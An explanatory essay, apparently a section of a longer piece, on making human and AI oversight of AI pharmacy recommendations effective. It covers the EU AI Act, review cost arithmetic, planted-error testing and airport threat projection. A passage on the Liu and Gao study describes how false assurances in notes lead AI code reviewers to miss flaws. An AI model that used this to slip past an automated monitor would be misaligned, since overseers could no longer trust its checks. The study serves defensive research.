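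Green's critics are right about redress, but redress doesn't require the signer to take all the blame. The pharmacy could name the pharmacist who made each decision and also accept responsibility for the time, tools and records it gave her. Deterrence is a weaker argument in a queue like hers, because she has 72 seconds for a check that takes three minutes, and the threat of a penalty can't change that. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that people can oversee a system effectively before relying on their oversight. For the pharmacy, suitable evidence would be the results of a test with planted errors rather than a count of 400 signatures a day.

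### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for decisions that people make.

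Kupfer's experiment suggests that a warning about system errors can increase checking, so it may be more useful than a reminder of responsibility. But warnings can also make people reject more of everything, as the false feedback did in Kunar's mammography experiment. Article 14's awareness requirement is modest, and the article doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require organisations to measure one. A pharmacy could train its staff about automation bias and give them an override button, and they could still approve most of the AI's errors.

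The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. That is close to an independent double check, although both people will normally be looking at the match the system proposed.

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The later date would probably apply to the pharmacist's software if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification.

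## When is the added review worth its time?

A check can catch errors and still cost more than it saves. Adding one to every item pays for itself if

*b* × *g* × *L* > *T* + *R*

Here *b* is the base rate of errors. The gain in catch rate, *g*, is the share of wrong items that reviewers stop with the extra check minus the share they stop without it. *L* is the average loss from a missed error, including the many that do no harm. *T* is the cost of the reviewer's time per item, and *R* is the cost per item of the false rejections and delays that the check adds.

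### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1% of renewals are wrong, that the check raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points, and that a missed error costs $5,000 on average. The check is worth $10 per renewal (0.01 × 0.20 × $5,000). If it takes 30 seconds and the pharmacist costs $60 an hour, her time costs $0.50. If she also stops one more correct renewal in every 100, and each of those costs $20 in phone calls and waiting, that adds about $0.20. The total cost is about $0.70 per renewal, so the check returns about 14 times what it costs.

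If only 0.01% of renewals are wrong, the same check saves an average of $0.10 and costs seven times that. With these figures, the check breaks even when about one renewal in 1,400 is wrong.

The loss from a missed error is the hardest number to estimate, but a pharmacy can calculate how large it must be for the check to break even. At a 1% base rate and a 20-point gain in the catch rate, the check breaks even if a missed error costs $350, and people who disagree about the true figure may still agree that it is higher. Longer checks need larger gains. Counting only the reviewer's time, a 6.6-second retyping step would need to raise the catch rate by about 0.2 points, while a nurse's 6.4-minute double check would need to raise it by about 13.

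Over a shift of 400 renewals, the 30-second check takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. That is $200 of the pharmacist's time to catch an extra 0.8 errors, and catching them is worth $4,000. But her shift is already full. Unless the pharmacy cuts her quota or adds staff, she has 42 seconds left for the rest of her work on each renewal, and she may start missing errors that she used to catch. The gain in catch rate has to account for those missed errors, so it could be negative.

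The gain may also shrink as the queue grows. Suppose it starts at 20 points and halves after every 100 renewals, and each hundred contains one error.

| Renewals | Gain in catch rate | Saved if a missed error costs $5,000 | Saved if it costs $1,000 | Cost of the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 20 points | $1,000 | $200 | $70 |
| 101–200 | 10 points | $500 | $100 | $70 |
| 201–300 | 5 points | $250 | $50 | $70 |
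| 301–400 | 2.5 points | $125 | $25 | $70 |

If a missed error costs $5,000, the check still pays for itself at the end of the shift, though it saves less than half of the $4,000. If a missed error costs $1,000, the check stops paying for itself after 200 renewals. A pharmacy that looked only at the average for the shift would miss this, because the total saving of $375 still exceeds the total cost of $280. It would be misled even more if it tested the check only on the first hundred renewals.

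Giving each reviewer fewer cases might work better. *Informatics applied to cytology* reports that US laboratory staff who examine cervical smears may screen no more than 100 slides in eight hours, which gives them nearly five minutes per slide. The same limit would give the pharmacist four times as long per renewal, but the pharmacy would need four times as many pharmacists.

Hospital pharmacies have used a rougher version of this calculation for years. In Relias Media's *How to reduce errors through verification and double checks* (2010), the consultant Carole Stockmeier advises matching the rigour of a check to the consequences and probability of an error and the complexity of the task. She also warns that unnecessary burden makes staff less likely to comply. Requiring a worthless check on low-risk renewals could therefore make staff less likely to properly carry out a useful check on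 dangerous drugs.

### Four ways to spend 200 minutes

The pharmacy could spend the same 3 hours and 20 minutes in other ways. As before, suppose that 40 of the 400 renewals rely on an old kidney test and that three of the four errors are among them. Suppose also that a five-minute review raises the catch rate by 60 percentage points. These figures are invented too.

| Use of the time | Extra errors caught per shift | Main weakness |
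| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds on all 400 renewals | 0.8 | The gain may fade, and some errors take longer to find |
| Five minutes on each of the 40 risky renewals | 1.8 | Nobody takes a closer look at the renewal with the fourth error |
| Five minutes on each of 40 random renewals | 0.24 | It misses most errors |
| Software checks all 400, and the pharmacist investigates what it flags | Depends on what the software checks | Software can miss errors too, and people may trust its silence |

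Cervical screening offers some evidence on whether to review everything quickly or a sample thoroughly. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, describes how British laboratories rechecked slides that a first screener had called normal. They could re-examine 10% of the slides at normal speed or spend 60 seconds on every one. The quick review became the recommended method because it was at least as good at preventing missed abnormalities. This isn't surprising, since a thorough review of a random tenth can't find more than about a tenth of what the first screener missed. But those reviewers were looking for abnormalities visible on a slide, and a quick review might do much worse with renewals, where the evidence may be in a letter that nobody has opened.

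Wales later moved towards selective review. From 2012, software analysed images of the slides, and only about 20% of the samples it classed as negative needed a manual quality check before the result went out. This saves a great deal of work, but the check can't catch errors in the other 80%.

The same problem would be worse in the pharmacy if the AI rated the risk of its own recommendations. The AI is using a kidney score of 58 for the metformin patient, so it would rate that renewal as safe. The pharmacy should choose risky items by signs that don't depend on the AI's conclusion, such as the drug, the age of the latest test, or hospital letters the AI never opened. Reviewers may also check unflagged items less carefully, as the British breast-screening readers apparently did.

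Selective review makes most sense when time is short. Of the 360 renewals that look safe, one (about 0.3%) is wrong. If the 30-second check gains 20 points there too, it is still worth $2.78 per renewal, about four times its cost. The pharmacy should start with the 40 risky renewals, but on these figures it should also check the others if it has time.

Random audits catch few errors directly, but they are the only way to find out what is going wrong among items that everyone considers safe. Measuring anything precisely with them takes a lot of time. If one approved renewal in 400 is wrong, auditing 40 a shift for 20 shifts would find about two errors in 800 renewals, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 0.9%. A small permanent audit of the low-risk group is still worthwhile because the risk rating may be wrong, and even one serious error there would be a reason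 to change how the pharmacy selects renewals.

### Can an AI do the checking?

Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so an automated check could be the best use of the pharmacy's money. A simple rule that compares the AI's kidney score with the laboratory's latest one takes none of the pharmacist's time until it finds a conflict, but it finds only the kinds of conflict its programmers anticipated. A second language model could look for a wider range of problems, but a reassuring explanation may mislead it as easily as it would a person.

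In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), Liu and Gao tested this with models that look for security flaws in code. They used 916 pairs of functions, each pair containing a flawed version and its repaired version. The models also received notes from a program that analyses code. Some notes gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others gave a false alarm that an existing check was missing. A model could disprove either kind by reading the code.

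False assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed notes containing a false alarm in 80% of its answers, but disputed those containing a false assurance in only 28%.

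The model could check most of the assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But during the ordinary review, being told that something had been checked apparently led it to look elsewhere. The metformin AI's "kidney function is adequate" is this kind of assurance, and a second model that reads it may not open the laboratory record.

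The size of the effect varied a lot. In a replication on seven new models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four. These seven models came from four Chinese developers, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the strongest current models may be harder to mislead. The false notes were also invented, and a real tool's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably help. When Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims to verify, accuracy on functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set of functions, it rose only from 38% to 45%, an increase that could be due to chance. Having the model judge the code before seeing the notes, much like asking a human reviewer to commit to a judgment first, also did little against false assurances.

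A separate verification step worked better. One request checked each note against the code, and the reviewing model then saw which notes the code contradicted. In a test Liu and Gao planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. For renewals, one system could similarly compare every factual claim on the panel with the patient's record, then show any contradictions to the pharmacist or a second AI. This wouldn't reveal relevant records the panel doesn't mention.

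### Supporting the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that AI agents wear down the skills and attention that people need to oversee them. Several of their many proposed remedies would use reviewers' attention more sparingly. Developers could define what an agent may do without approval, so that people review only what needs their judgement and software checks the rest. The agent could also finish a logical unit of work and present the changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate.

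Other proposals would change the reviewer's job. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep their skills. They would also drop targets that reward volume and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval. For the pharmacist, this would mean ending the quota of 400 and having her assess some renewals from scratch.

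The paper draws these proposals from research in other fields and doesn't test them as a package. Some could backfire. Reviewing related changes together may help a programmer see a mistake, but batches also made it easy for Cigna's doctors to sign 50 denials in ten seconds. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotations, unlike prompts that ask for more thought, still work when the reviewer's judgement is failing.

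The paper also suggests monitoring the reviewers. An employer could watch for people who get faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. For example, a pharmacist who knows the system times her could leave each renewal open for a minute without reading it.

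Careful review is harder to fake when some errors are planted. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

### How airports plant threats

Many airports already test their staff this way. Threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a security officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a planted image. If it was, the officer examines the bag again with the image removed. European rules require extra training for officers who score below a threshold.

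Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

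Scores from planted images nevertheless overstated how well officers detected real items, since officers caught a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the planted images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, looked for reasons by having 83 officers examine 600 of these images. About one in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Removing that clue would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A bigger problem was that the system often put threats in nearly empty bags or among a few loose items, while a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Without those easy images, the detection rate was about 10 points lower.

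Planted threats may make officers better at finding real ones, but this is less certain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. In one of the paper's own letter-search experiments, planting targets raised detection of the more often planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, but a quarter of the displays contained planted targets. Airports plant threats far less often, so the benefit there could be smaller.

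An agency may collect the scores but not use them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, found that airports sent incomplete results to the national database every year from 2009 to 2014, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) hadn't analysed the results nationally. After analysing several months of data, TSA concluded in 2017 that the images kept officers vigilant but were little use for designing training, because the system inserted them at random. It preferred intelligence, covert tests and focused training sessions.

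### How a pharmacy could measure its own reviewers

A pharmacy could plant four wrong renewals in each shift, which would take about five minutes of the pharmacist's time at 72 seconds each. The software would have to keep every planted renewal from reaching a patient, whatever she decided, and tell her immediately afterwards that it was a test. It should never suggest that a renewal is safe because it isn't a test, a mistaken inference that Buser and colleagues warn about in baggage screening.

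The planted errors should resemble real ones, including the difficult kinds. A kidney score of 2 would be too easy to spot. The pharmacy could instead take a real record of a patient whose kidneys had got worse and show the AI's recommendation with the earlier score. It should also plant unopened letters, misread reports and faulty inferences, because reviewers who catch most errors of one kind may still miss the others. It should replace the examples regularly, before staff learn to recognise them.

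One pharmacist would see about 80 planted errors in 20 shifts. If she caught 60, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 65% and 83%. That range is narrow enough to show that she isn't approving everything, but too wide to rank her against a colleague. At the European airport, a roughly reliable comparison required about 100 planted images per officer, and scores reliable enough to justify consequences for individuals required more than 200 on average. The number needed rose as officers improved, because most of them were scoring close to the maximum.

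Testing the extra check takes fewer errors, because the pharmacy can pool results from all its staff. It could randomly assign some shifts to use the check and others to carry on as before. If pharmacists catch half of the planted errors without the check, about 90 errors under each arrangement would give the pharmacy an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate to 70%. Detecting a rise to 55% would take nearly 1,600 under each. The pharmacy would need somewhat more than this in practice, because results from the same pharmacist tend to be more alike than results from different ones, and these numbers don't account for that.

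The pharmacy should plant errors at random points in the queue for several months to see whether the gain fades over a shift or as the check becomes routine. It also needs the false rejection rate, which it can't get from planted errors. The airport study had the same gap, since officers often stop ordinary bags for good reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. In the pharmacy, a colleague could re-examine the renewals that the pharmacist stopped, perhaps 15 a shift, and count how many were correct. This count matters especially if the scores affect anyone's job, because the easiest way to catch every planted error is to stop more renewals.

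The measured gain can then replace the invented 20 points in the calculation. If the gain were three points, the check would be worth $1.50 per renewal at a loss of $5,000 per missed error, about twice its cost of $0.70. At a loss of $1,000, it would be worth only $0.30, and the pharmacy should spend the time on something else.
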